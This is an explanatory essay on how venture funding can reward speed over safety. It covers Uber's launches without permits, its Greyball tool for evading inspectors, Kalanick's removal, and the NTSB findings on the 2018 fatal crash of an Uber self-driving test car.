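# Venture-funded growth and safety shortcuts at startups before the AI boom, and what they teach about AI developers

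## How venture funding works and why it can reward speed over safety

Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies, expecting most to fail and a few to repay the whole fund. In the 2010s, they financed the growth of several American startups that later became known for misconduct, including Uber (ride-hailing), Theranos (blood tests), Juul (e-cigarettes) and WeWork (shared offices). Some of these companies broke rules to grow, some removed safeguards, and some made false claims. The developers of today's most capable AI systems also grew on very large sums of private money, so the older cases seem like a natural source of lessons for them.

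The value of those lessons depends on three questions that people tend to confuse: what a company did, whether its investors' money caused it to act that way, and who was harmed. The second is harder to answer than the first, because a reckless founder or an absent regulator might have led to the same result at a company funded by a bank loan. The harm sometimes fell on the investors themselves and sometimes on patients, pedestrians or teenagers who had no part in the deal.

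### The fund and its few winners

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. It raises a fund from limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. They supply most of the cash, and the firm, as general partner, runs the fund and chooses the companies. Carta, whose software tracks who owns startups, reports in *New data* that the median venture fund manager commits 1.7% of the fund's size.

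Venture fund managers are usually paid "2 and 20", which means a yearly fee of about 2% of the money committed plus about 20% of any profit the fund makes (Broughman and Wansley, *Risk-Seeking Governance*, 2023). The 20%, called carried interest, gives the manager a share of the gains but no matching share of the losses.

Most of the investments do badly. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reported figures from the firm Correlation Ventures showing that almost two thirds of financings over the previous decade lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times the stake or more. Broughman and Wansley cite data from one large investor in venture funds, in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. In their example, a fund invests equally in twenty startups. Nineteen fail completely and the last returns sixty times the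 money invested in it, so the fund triples its capital.

Nobody can reliably pick the sixty-fold company beforehand. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes the odds of success as low, extremely skewed and unknowable until someone invests. So a fund wants every company it backs to have a chance of becoming enormous, and a company that settles into modest profit does little for it. The gap in returns between funds reflects this. Among funds started in 2017, Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* puts the median at 1.89 times the money paid in and the threshold for the top tenth at 4.08 times.

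### Rounds, shares and board seats

Startups raise money in rounds, starting with a seed round and continuing with Series A, Series B and so on. A round usually covers twelve to twenty-four months of spending. Investors and founders agree on milestones for that period, and a company that misses them may be unable to raise the next round. This is probably the most direct way venture funding rewards speed. If a safety check delays a launch by six months, the company can spend half of a twelve-month round during the delay.

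Each round creates new shares, which shrinks everyone else's percentage. The capitalization table, or cap table, lists who owns a company's shares and on what terms. Venture investors nearly always buy preferred stock, which carries a liquidation preference. The SEC (2024), the US markets regulator, defines this in its glossary of fundraising terms as a right to be paid before other investors when the company is sold or wound up. The standard preference is "1x", meaning the investors get their original money back before the founders and staff, who hold common stock, receive anything.

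The mobile-security startup Good Technology shows how these terms can affect a board's decisions. Broughman and Wansley recount that in March 2015 its board turned down an $825 million offer because it expected a stock-market listing to value the company at $1 billion or more. Quarterly results then disappointed, and the board postponed the listing. One venture investor on the board said he would not sell for less than $1.5 billion. In September the company was sold to BlackBerry for $425 million, of which the common shareholders got $40 million. They sued, and the case settled for $52 million. No outsiders were harmed, but the investors clearly preferred the chance of a very large outcome to a decent one.

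Investors are supposed to restrain founders as well as fund them. The firm that leads a round usually appoints a board member and often negotiates vetoes over major decisions, such as selling the company. Over several rounds, investors have traditionally gained control of the board, and with it the power to replace the chief executive.

That power has weakened. Founder-friendly terms leave founders in control of the board or the votes and limit what investors can do. One common device is the super-voting share, which carries more than one vote. Founders usually hold these shares, so they can win every ballot with a minority of the stock. Broughman and Wansley report that the proportion of startup boards under venture investors' control after the Series A round fell from 37.3% in 2002 to 10.1% in 2017. They also report that unequal voting shares appeared in fewer than 10% of venture-backed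 listings in the 1990s and 2000s and in around 30% more recently. They cite a mid-1990s study which found that 40% of founders lost the chief executive's job within forty months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, by contrast, about 15% had replaced the founder after four years. These last two samples differ, so they give only a rough measure of the drop.

The usual explanation for investors' light oversight is that they were competing to put too much money into too few promising companies. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, said investors went easy on governance for fear of "losing the next big one". Broughman and Wansley think competition is only part of it, and that investors also offer founders lighter oversight in exchange for their willingness to gamble. The venture investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX took no board seats and did not notice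 the company taking billions of dollars of customers' money.

### Why companies stay private longer

Successful startups used to face outside scrutiny fairly early, when they listed on the stock market through an initial public offering (IPO). Ewens and Farre-Mensa's *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* traces part of the change to a 1996 American law, the National Securities Markets Improvement Act. Before the act, a private fund could have no more than 100 investors if it wanted to avoid regulation as a public investment company. The act lifted that cap for funds whose investors are all wealthy people or large institutions. It also spared startups from complying separately with the securities rules of each state where they sold shares.

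Private funding grew after the law changed. Startups at least four years old raised $1.3 billion privately in 1995 and $33 billion in 2015, according to *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of that research. Of companies that first raised venture money in 1994, 26% went public, compared with 2% to 3% of those that started in 2000 or later. That comparison probably overstates the law's effect, since the 1994 group matured during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Companies that do go public also take longer, with the median time from first funding to IPO rising from about four years to seven. Ewens and Farre-Mensa attribute these changes to founders who prefer to stay private and now have the bargaining power to do so, rather than to a broken market.

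Outsiders learn much less about a private company than about a listed one, which must publish regular financial reports. A startup selling shares privately typically files a Form D, which the SEC describes as a brief notice with basic facts such as the executives' names, the size of the offering and the date of the first sale. Investors can ask for more, but customers, journalists and most employees can't see accounts the company doesn't publish.

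### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A venture fund has invested $10 million in a startup. If the startup succeeds, the fund gets back $500 million, fifty times its stake. Otherwise it gets nothing. The chance of success is 10%. Skipping a safety check would let the startup reach the market before its rivals and raise that chance to 12%, but it would also create a 5% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of harm to people outside the company.

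| | With the check | Without the check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's expected payout | 10% of $500 million = $50 million | 12% of $500 million = $60 million | $10 million more |
| Expected harm to outsiders | none | 5% of $2 billion = $100 million | $100 million more |

The shortcut benefits the fund even though it does more harm than good overall. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a deal an externality. The fund is shielded from this harm by limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so it can lose no more than its $10 million. Victims can sue the startup, but once its assets and insurance run out they have nothing left to collect, and lawyers then call the company judgment-proof. The fund's limited partners are also protected, since they can't lose more than they committed to the fund. A general partner's liability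 is in principle unlimited, as Carta's *The anatomy of a modern fund structure* explains, but it covers the fund's own debts, not those of a company in which the fund holds shares.

All shareholders have limited liability, but venture capital is unusual in the size of the potential gain. If the fund could at most double its $10 million, raising the chance of success by two percentage points would be worth $400,000 to it, and a modest risk of a lawsuit would outweigh that. A bank that had lent the $10 million would gain even less, because a lender receives the same principal and interest whether the company does well or spectacularly well.

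The table leaves out the possibility that the accident may ruin the company. If ruinous accidents strike at random, and always before the fund sells its shares, the chance of a payout is 95% of 12%, or 11.4%. The expected payout is then $57 million, and the shortcut still pays. But a startup needs a lot of customers to do $2 billion of harm, so accidents may well cluster among the companies that were about to succeed. If they all happen at those companies, the fund's chance of a payout drops to 7% and its expected payout to $35 million, which is worse than not investing. The result therefore depends heavily on timing, because a fund that sells before the harm comes to light keeps its gains.

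The example's result also depends on the chance of an accident, which nobody knows in real cases. At 0.5%, the expected harm would only equal the fund's gain. The table also leaves out the benefits a faster launch may bring customers.

### What pulls the other way

Lawsuits and fines lower the value of the company, and so of the fund's shares. In the example, making the fund bear a tenth of the expected harm would wipe out its gain. Courts can also end a business. Aereo, a venture-backed startup, sold customers antennas for watching broadcast television over the internet. The Supreme Court held in June 2014 that this violated copyright law, and by November the company was bankrupt. Individuals who commit fraud can go to prison, because limited liability doesn't protect them from criminal punishment.

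Reputation is also a weaker check than one would hope, even though a venture firm has to persuade limited partners to back its next fund and a founder may want to start another company. Broughman and Wansley observe that venture investors almost never sue founders or criticize them in public. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Venture Fraud* that founders accused of fraud went on to start as many venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused.

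The fund must also eventually sell its shares. A company that lists on a stock exchange suddenly has to disclose more, and a scandal can stop the listing or lower its price. Investors therefore have a strong reason to clean up a company shortly before an IPO but a much weaker one in earlier years, and companies now stay private for longer.

### Three kinds of conduct

People often use "cutting corners" to describe behavior that differs in important ways, and one kind is defying a rule. Airbnb ignored restrictions on short-term rentals, and the fantasy-sports companies FanDuel and DraftKings disregarded gambling laws. They did so openly, sometimes with a legal argument that the rules did not apply, while trying to win so many users that politicians would legalize the product. People disagree about whether this benefits society, since some of the rules may have deserved to be repealed. Regulators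 can at least respond to open defiance, which they cannot do when a company hides its activity from inspectors.

Thinning a safety margin means removing a check, a backup or an experienced member of staff that would have caught a failure. This may be legal and deceive no one, and usually nothing goes wrong. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture investor, recommends something close to this in "blitzscaling", his advice for startups that need to grow very fast. It includes spending less on security at first and letting some "fires burn". He recalls that he and his colleagues at the payments company PayPal began processing payments with no solution to card fraud or illegal transactions. PayPal absorbed the cost of the fraud itself, but it also put off work on illegal transactions until volumes grew, and those can hurt other people, as in the invented example. Hoffman does set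 a limit, saying that a first product should embarrass its makers but not get them indicted.

Lying about what a product does differs from ordinary risk-taking. Dyck and colleagues distinguish fraud by its material misrepresentation, a false statement or omission about something important, which American law forbids at both private and listed companies. The investor is often among those deceived, and a fund can't knowingly gamble on a danger that the founder has hidden from it. Venture funding may still have contributed to the lie if pressure to show progress before the next round tempted the founder, or if investors neglected due diligence, the checks they make on a company's claims before investing.

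### Other explanations for the same behavior

When a venture-backed company misbehaves, the cause may be the founder's character rather than the funding. Misconduct that began before the large investments arrived would be evidence for this, as would better behavior under a new chief executive with the same investors and the same need for growth. The two causes are hard to separate completely, though, because venture investors look for people who like risk. Josh Kopelman of the venture firm First Round Capital compares his money to jet fuel and says that "some people don't want to build a jet".

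Weak regulation may also explain safety shortcuts. Where the law is unclear or nobody enforces it, a company may take shortcuts however it raised its money. Comparing startups with older firms in the same trade, funded by ordinary shareholders and bank loans, would help show whether venture funding made a difference.

Competition tempts any company to skip steps, and a listed corporation or a family business can feel that pressure as strongly as a startup. If rivals with different kinds of funding took the same shortcut at the same time, competition explains it better than venture capital does. But venture money sometimes creates the competitive pressure by subsidizing prices below cost, which rivals then have to match.

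## Uber's evasion of regulators and the removal of its chief executive

Uber's app lets people call a driver, and the company takes a percentage of each fare. When it started in San Francisco, around 2010, large American cities typically required each taxi to have a license, called a medallion, limited the number of medallions, and set fares by formula. Uber's UberX service let people with no commercial approval drive passengers in their own cars. Few cities had rules that allowed this, so the company usually launched first and sought permission later.

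Uber openly defied these rules for several years. In March 2017 the New York Times revealed that the company had also been secretly keeping inspectors out of its cars. That June, investors forced out Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive. The link between the revelation and his removal is weaker than the timing makes it look.

### How Uber entered a city

Uber's campaign in Portland, Oregon, illustrates its method. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes how the company gave away ice cream around the city for a day, which gave it a list of potential supporters. Almost 1,700 people signed a petition to let Uber operate. In July 2014 it opened just across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in several of Portland's suburbs. Portland's mayor later complained that Uber had "surrounded us".

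Uber launched in Portland itself on December 5, 2014, without a permit. It advertised a well-known local bagpiper on a unicycle as its first rider and threw a party where guests could send postcards to the mayor. More than 7,000 people signed a petition supporting the company in the first four hours.

According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), the city ordered Uber to stop its illegal service and took it to court. Uber agreed to suspend its service on December 21. But the city council had also set up a task force that month to review its rules, and in April 2015, after four months off Portland's streets, Uber returned legally under a trial program. Permanent regulations for companies like Uber followed in December 2015.

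Elsewhere Uber spent heavily to become popular before regulators could react. In San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by 25%, more than the 20% or so it normally kept, and made up the difference to drivers, so it was paying part of its passengers' fares. Press reports in 2015 put its operating losses at $470 million on revenue of $410 million. Venture funding probably mattered most to this strategy because private investors covered such losses.

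Once Uber had enough riders, it could use them to pressure officials. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, who spent a weekend answering hundreds of angry emails. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed a cap on the company's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a predicted 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and linked to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the cap.

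Supporters and critics called this growing "too big to ban". It did not always work. In 2015 a German court banned Uber from using non-professional drivers, according to a case study from Auburn University. New York's council took up the issue again in August 2018 and froze new licenses for ride-hailing cars for a year. Barry and Pollman think the method works best on city and state politicians, who need votes, and worst on federal judges, who are not elected. The television startup Aereo, for example, could not use its subscribers' support to win over the Supreme Court.

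### A business plan that needs the law to change

Barry and Pollman call this approach regulatory entrepreneurship, which they define as entering a line of business where changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly protects a business that is already legal and profitable, whereas Uber's future depended on winning the political fight. A promise from regulators not to enforce the existing law would serve Uber as well as a new statute.

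There is a good case for companies enlisting their customers to fight some regulations. Some laws greatly benefit a small group while slightly harming everyone else. Limits on taxi medallions, for example, are worth a great deal to medallion owners, while each passenger pays a little more or waits a little longer. The owners therefore organize to keep the limits, and passengers don't bother to oppose them. Uber had its own financial reason to fight such limits, and its app made it easy for passengers to join in. Tesla used a similar plan against state laws that forced carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and made more progress than much larger manufacturers had in decades of trying. Uber's riders also gained directly from cheaper and more available cars, though part of the low price came from investor subsidies that could not last.

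The first objection is that Uber chose which rules to fight. Barry and Pollman point out that these businesses seek profit, so they will push for rules that suit them but may not suit the public. Both expect the overall effect to be a government more responsive to business. Uber's campaigns also gave users a one-sided account. For example, the 25-minute wait in New York was the company's own prediction.

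A more serious problem is that taxi laws serve different purposes. Limits on the number of cabs mainly protect existing owners, while driver background checks, insurance requirements and vehicle inspections protect passengers and other people on the road. A company that ignores all of these laws until politicians give way is also ignoring the rules that protect the public, even if it publicly argues only against the limits on cabs.

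The people who made these decisions took little personal risk. Yishan Wong, an early PayPal employee who later ran Reddit, defended launching in legal gray areas when the product was very valuable and the company was not doing something "morally egregious". He observed that in such cases the worst outcome for a company's officers was usually that lawsuits would destroy the business. Drivers faced more risk, since police could fine them or impound their cars. In Paris, Uber paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising.

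Barry and Pollman think startups do this disproportionately often because they have no established business to lose and their investors expect large risks. Google was already an established company when it developed self-driving cars, which needed new laws, and it persuaded four states and Washington, D.C. to allow tests on public roads. Barry and Pollman call Google the exception that proves the rule, because its founders had kept voting control after it went public and could ignore impatient shareholders. That suggests founder control may matter as much as venture money, and Uber had both.

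### How Greyball worked

When Uber launched openly in a city, inspectors could order rides, check the drivers and cars, and collect evidence for court. Uber used software called Greyball to stop them from doing this.

It belonged to a larger program called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service", which tried to predict whether a ride request was genuine. Fortune's *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017) reports that current and former employees told Reuters the program analyzed credit cards, device identification and location data. To find officials, Uber checked whether a card was linked to a credit union used by police, looked at people's social media profiles, and watched for people using the app near government offices.

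Uber then tagged the official's account. The official saw what looked like the normal app, but the cars on the map were fake, or no cars seemed to be available. If a driver picked up a tagged official by mistake, Uber sometimes called the driver and said to end the ride. The New York Times, which first reported this on March 3, 2017, found that Uber had used the tool in Boston, Las Vegas and Paris and in countries including Australia, China and South Korea. It also reported that Uber's general counsel had approved the program.

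In a statement quoted by Vanian (2017) in *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program*, Uber replied that the program denied rides to "fraudulent users who are violating our terms of service". Uber said these included people who meant to hurt drivers, competitors who wanted to disrupt the service, and opponents who worked with officials on "secret 'stings'" against drivers.

The first two are reasonable, because Uber's drivers did face violent threats in some countries and a company needs a way to refuse dangerous passengers. The third describes law enforcement. Posing as a customer is a normal way to inspect taxis and ride-hailing cars, and a company's terms of service cannot make such an inspection fraudulent.

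Five days after the story, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, announced that the company was "expressly prohibiting" the use of Greyball against local regulators (Fortune, 2017). He said it would take some time to make sure everyone obeyed. The ban covered only this use, and Uber kept the underlying program.

### What Portland found

Portland's investigation produced the most detailed public evidence of Greyball in use. Uber admitted to the city that it had tagged 17 accounts between December 5 and December 19, 2014, and the bureau identified 16 of them as belonging to government officials. Greyball blocked 29 ride requests. One inspector swore in court papers in 2014 that four drivers in a row had accepted and then canceled a ride outside a concert hall within half an hour, but the inspector had no way of knowing why.

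The operation was smaller than these numbers suggest. Only three of the 17 tagged people asked for a ride and were refused, according to the records Uber gave the city. The Portland Mercury noted that 26 of the 29 requests came from a single account. Uber's lawyers said the company had used the tool "exceedingly sparingly" in Portland, out of concern that the city would penalize its drivers. The figures support that description, but it is a weak defense because Portland had so few people inspecting ride-hailing cars that Uber only needed to block a few accounts.

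The bureau also tried to find out whether Greyball had continued after Uber became legal in April 2015. Inspectors audited some drivers by ordering rides through the app and others by walking up to cars in the airport waiting lot. Uber could in theory manipulate the app audits by sending its best drivers. If it was doing so, those drivers should have done noticeably better than the ones at the airport. The bureau compared the two groups by violations, age and length of service, and found no marked difference. It acknowledged that this could not prove that Uber had stopped.

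Much less is known about how widely Uber used the tool elsewhere in the United States. Portland sent questions to sixty other agencies, and seventeen replied. Seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had used this kind of software, and four said they had evidence, though in one case this was only an impression that drivers took twice as long to reach undercover inspectors. The agencies that replied may not be typical. But only eight of them inspected ride-hailing cars on the street, so most of the others would have had trouble noticing Greyball even if Uber had used it on them.

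Uber first declined to give Portland the software or the instructions for using it, and city commissioner Dan Saltzman sought a subpoena. The council had last taken that step when it was investigating the energy-trading company Enron, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017). Uber complied after Saltzman sought the subpoena. Monahan reported in *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* that the city closed the case in September 2017 without a fine, and that Saltzman said it had found no evidence that Uber denied service to poorer areas.

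Lyft, Uber's main rival, also had venture investors, needed to grow quickly and entered cities without permission. New York's attorney general wrote in 2014 that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York". Yet Lyft told Portland that it had never used anything like Greyball, and the city found no evidence that it had. Funding and competition may explain why both companies launched illegally, but they don't explain why Uber's managers chose to build a system to deceive inspectors. One comparison can't settle the matter, especially since Portland relied partly on Lyft's word.

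It is also hard to say how much harm Greyball did. The bureau did not connect any injury to the blocked inspections in Portland. But the tool made it harder for a city to learn whether a driver had insurance or a car was safe. That put passengers and other road users at risk, and they could not have known that inspections had been blocked.

### The criminal inquiry and the Uber Files

A federal grand jury in Northern California subpoenaed Uber for documents about how Greyball worked and where the company had used it. Reuters reported in May 2017 that this was part of a criminal investigation. It was not clear what crime Uber might have committed. Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University, suggested that Greyball might violate the federal law against computer fraud or amount to obstruction of justice, depending on local laws. Uber's board hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling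 for its own review.

By October 2017 the Justice Department was running at least five criminal inquiries into Uber, according to *Uber May Be Facing Even More Legal Trouble Than We Thought* (Smith, 2017). One concerned possibly illegal pricing, and another concerned the alleged theft of self-driving car designs from Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The department is not known to have announced either charges over Greyball or a decision to drop the inquiry, and no court has ruled on whether the software broke federal law. The department closed a separate investigation into possible improper payments abroad without taking action, as Fox Business' *DOJ drops Uber investigation into alleged improper payments* reported. In 2022, the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California ended another case, about a data breach that Uber had concealed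 in 2016. The same office had told Portland about its inquiry into Uber, but the agreement covers only the conduct described in its statement of facts.

In September 2017, London's transport authority found Uber unfit to operate and refused to renew its license, partly because of how the company had explained its Greyball tool. Uber appealed and in June 2018 won a license for fifteen months instead of the usual five years.

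More evidence of concealment appeared in July 2022, when the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing the Uber Files. These were more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017, leaked by the company's former European lobbyist Mark MacGann. They showed that Uber had a "kill switch", which cut an office's access to computer systems when the authorities raided it. Staff used it at least a dozen times, in countries including France, the Netherlands and India. Kalanick's spokesperson said the system protected trade secrets and customers' privacy, it deleted nothing, and Uber's lawyers had approved it.

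The files also contained a 2016 exchange about a planned demonstration by Uber drivers in Paris. Colleagues warned that angry taxi drivers might attack the demonstrators. Kalanick answered that the protest was "worth it" and that violence would guarantee success. The spokesperson denied that Kalanick had ever wanted to exploit violence at drivers' expense. Other documents described private contacts with senior politicians, including Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister. Macron backed Uber's efforts to loosen the rules and later defended doing so.

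Uber said in 2022 that it would not make excuses for past behavior that did not fit its present values. The kill switch obstructed a different kind of inspection from Greyball, by a different method, and senior managers sometimes ordered its use. That makes it harder to believe that Greyball was just the work of an overeager technical team.

### The investor revolt of 2017

Greyball was only one of Uber's problems in early 2017. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment that the company had failed to punish. Uber asked Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its workplace. Alphabet's self-driving car company sued Uber over the alleged theft of its designs. Then a video showed Kalanick swearing at an Uber driver who had complained about pay. Kalanick apologized and admitted that he needed "leadership help". The Greyball story appeared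 a few days later.

In June, Holder's law firm, Covington & Burling, gave the board 47 recommendations, and the board adopted them all. They included handing some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other people, appointing an independent chair and giving the board more control over management. Uber published the recommendations on June 13, but not the evidence behind them. Kalanick announced an indefinite leave of absence the same day.

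On June 20, five investors sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign immediately and permanently. They also asked for an experienced chief financial officer. The New York Times named the investors as Benchmark, First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and the fund manager Fidelity, and reported that together they held about 40% of the votes. Kalanick resigned as chief executive that day but stayed on the board.

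Kalanick resigned under pressure rather than being formally dismissed, and the voting arrangements help explain why. He owned about 10% of Uber's stock but had 16% of the votes, according to Stanford Law School. Inc42's *Uber Investor Benchmark Capital Sues Former CEO Travis Kalanick For Fraud* reports that in June 2016 Uber enlarged its board from eight voting seats to eleven and gave Kalanick the sole right to fill the new ones. After resigning, he took one of those seats, which left two he could give to allies.

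Benchmark sued Kalanick over the board seats in August. Its *Verified Complaint* (2017) accused him of fraud and of trying to "entrench himself" on the board. It said that he had hidden "gross mismanagement and other misconduct" when the seats were created, and that Benchmark would never have agreed to them had it known. Kalanick's lawyers replied that the dispute belonged in private arbitration. They also said that his work had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion, as Fortune (2017) reported.

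A judge paused the lawsuit so that an arbitrator could hear it. In October 2017 the board agreed to changes that would take effect if a planned investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, went through. Each share would carry one vote, ending the super-voting rights of Kalanick and of early investors such as Benchmark. The board would also grow again, so that three seats would make up a smaller share of it. The deal closed in January 2018 and Benchmark dropped its case, so no court or arbitrator decided whether Kalanick had deceived it.

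### Why the investors waited

Concern about the law is the least convincing explanation. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city, and its later fights with regulators were front-page news. Benchmark had backed the company since 2011, and Bill Gurley, the partner who said investors feared losing the next big one, sat on Uber's board for most of that time. Benchmark still approved Kalanick's three extra board seats in 2016. The firm may not have known about Greyball then, but it certainly knew that breaking taxi rules was a large part of the business it had invested in.

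The timing also suggests that Greyball was not the main cause of the chief executive's removal. Investors sent their letter three and a half months after the New York Times story, but only a week after Uber published Holder's recommendations, which were mostly about management and the treatment of employees.

Reputation explains more. Breaking taxi rules had been fairly good for Uber's image, since many riders disliked taxis and enjoyed seeing the company win. Harassment and the abuse of a driver hurt it. Customers could switch to Lyft in seconds, and engineers could work elsewhere. The scandals probably also lowered what new investors would pay. SoftBank bought most of its stake from existing shareholders at a price that valued Uber at about $48 billion, down from $68 billion before the scandals, though some of that discount came from selling a large block of private shares quickly.

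Benchmark's large gain may also have changed its attitude to risk. By 2017 its stake was worth more than $7 billion on paper, so a 1% fall in Uber's value would cost it $70 million, almost six times its original investment. Unlike the fund in the invented example, Benchmark now had a great deal to lose, and a founder who kept creating scandals threatened its gains.

Benchmark could collect those billions only by selling its shares, so the planned listing was probably another motive. The investors' demand for a chief financial officer fits this, because Uber had not had a permanent one since 2015 and could hardly go public without one. The SoftBank agreement included a plan to list by 2019. This motive can't be separated from the concern about reputation, since a scandal matters more to shareholders who are about to sell.

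Investors may have wanted to act earlier but been unable to, because they had already given away the power to do so. If so, the founder-friendly terms were the problem, but Benchmark had agreed to those terms and, as late as 2016, agreed to make them even more favorable to the founder. Benchmark also had a board seat, which let it ask questions.

Dara Khosrowshahi, previously head of the travel company Expedia, became chief executive in August 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice later credited Uber with spending heavily to rebuild its legal, security and compliance departments. Many of the same investors still owned the company and wanted it to grow, so the improvement is some evidence that the founder had been a large part of the problem. But Uber was preparing to go public by then, and would have needed to improve under almost any chief executive.

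In April 2019, Uber disclosed that the Justice Department was still conducting criminal investigations of the company, as Fox Business' *The Latest* (2019) reported. Uber went public the next month with the investigations unresolved.

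## The 2018 fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car

In 2015 Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group to develop self-driving cars. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the group's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in self-driving mode. The Uber employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking down toward a phone.

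This case differs from Greyball. Uber's tests were legal in Arizona, and the company had reduced a safety margin rather than hidden from inspectors. Travis Kalanick had also stepped down as chief executive nearly nine months before the crash.

Most of the evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data, which Uber supplied, and video of the road and the operator.

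### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber had added computers, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to the car, a Volvo XC90. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. Herzberg was crossing from the median, from the car's left to its right, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The radar first detected her when the car was about 350 feet away.

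| Seconds before impact | Speed | System's label for Herzberg | System's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
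| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency begins and system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system starts a plan to slow gradually |
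| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors therefore worked fairly well, but the system failed to predict where Herzberg would go. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and the "goal" that objects of its type usually have. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, would normally keep moving along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

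Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the system assumed she was traveling along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would.

Uber had also not designed its software to account for pedestrians whose goal was to cross outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalking, and they told investigators that they regularly saw it on these roads.

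### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over.

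Uber said it did this because of false alarms. A system in development will sometimes detect a hazard that isn't there, and braking hard each time would endanger the people in the car and the traffic behind it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms, but they suggest that it was reasonable to worry about sudden stops.

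The rule for what happened after that second is harder to defend. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down only gradually, even though braking hard would reduce the speed of the impact and make a pedestrian much more likely to survive.

Uber relied on the operator to deal with these situations, but the system gave no warning when the one-second delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

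### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have done

The following calculation is idealized. It uses the recorded speeds and ignores the time the brakes take to respond. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was traveling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second. From the speeds recorded after that, it was about 22.2 meters (73 feet) from the point of impact. Under constant braking, the square of the final speed equals the square of the starting speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance:

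19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.2) ≈ 62

Taking the square root of 62 gives a speed of about 7.9 meters per second, so the car would have hit Herzberg at 17 to 18 mph. It would also have reached her about 0.4 seconds later, and she might have taken another half step out of its way.

However, Uber's system could not have applied 7 m/s² at once. With its limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would barely have reached full braking before the impact. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

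| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s², building up at Uber's limit | 30 to 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², building up at the faster limit Uber adopted later | 22 to 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 to 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, roughly the hardest braking police calculated for that road | Car stops just short of her |

Removing just the one-second delay would therefore have helped only a little, because the limits on braking mattered at least as much. Recognizing the danger earlier would have helped far more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 meters away and could have stopped comfortably, even with both of Uber's limits in place.

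### The safeguards Uber removed or never had

The NTSB criticized Uber for testing its software on public roads without enough redundancy, meaning other safeguards that would still work when the software failed. It did not criticize Uber simply because the software had faults, which are bound to occur in an experimental driving system.

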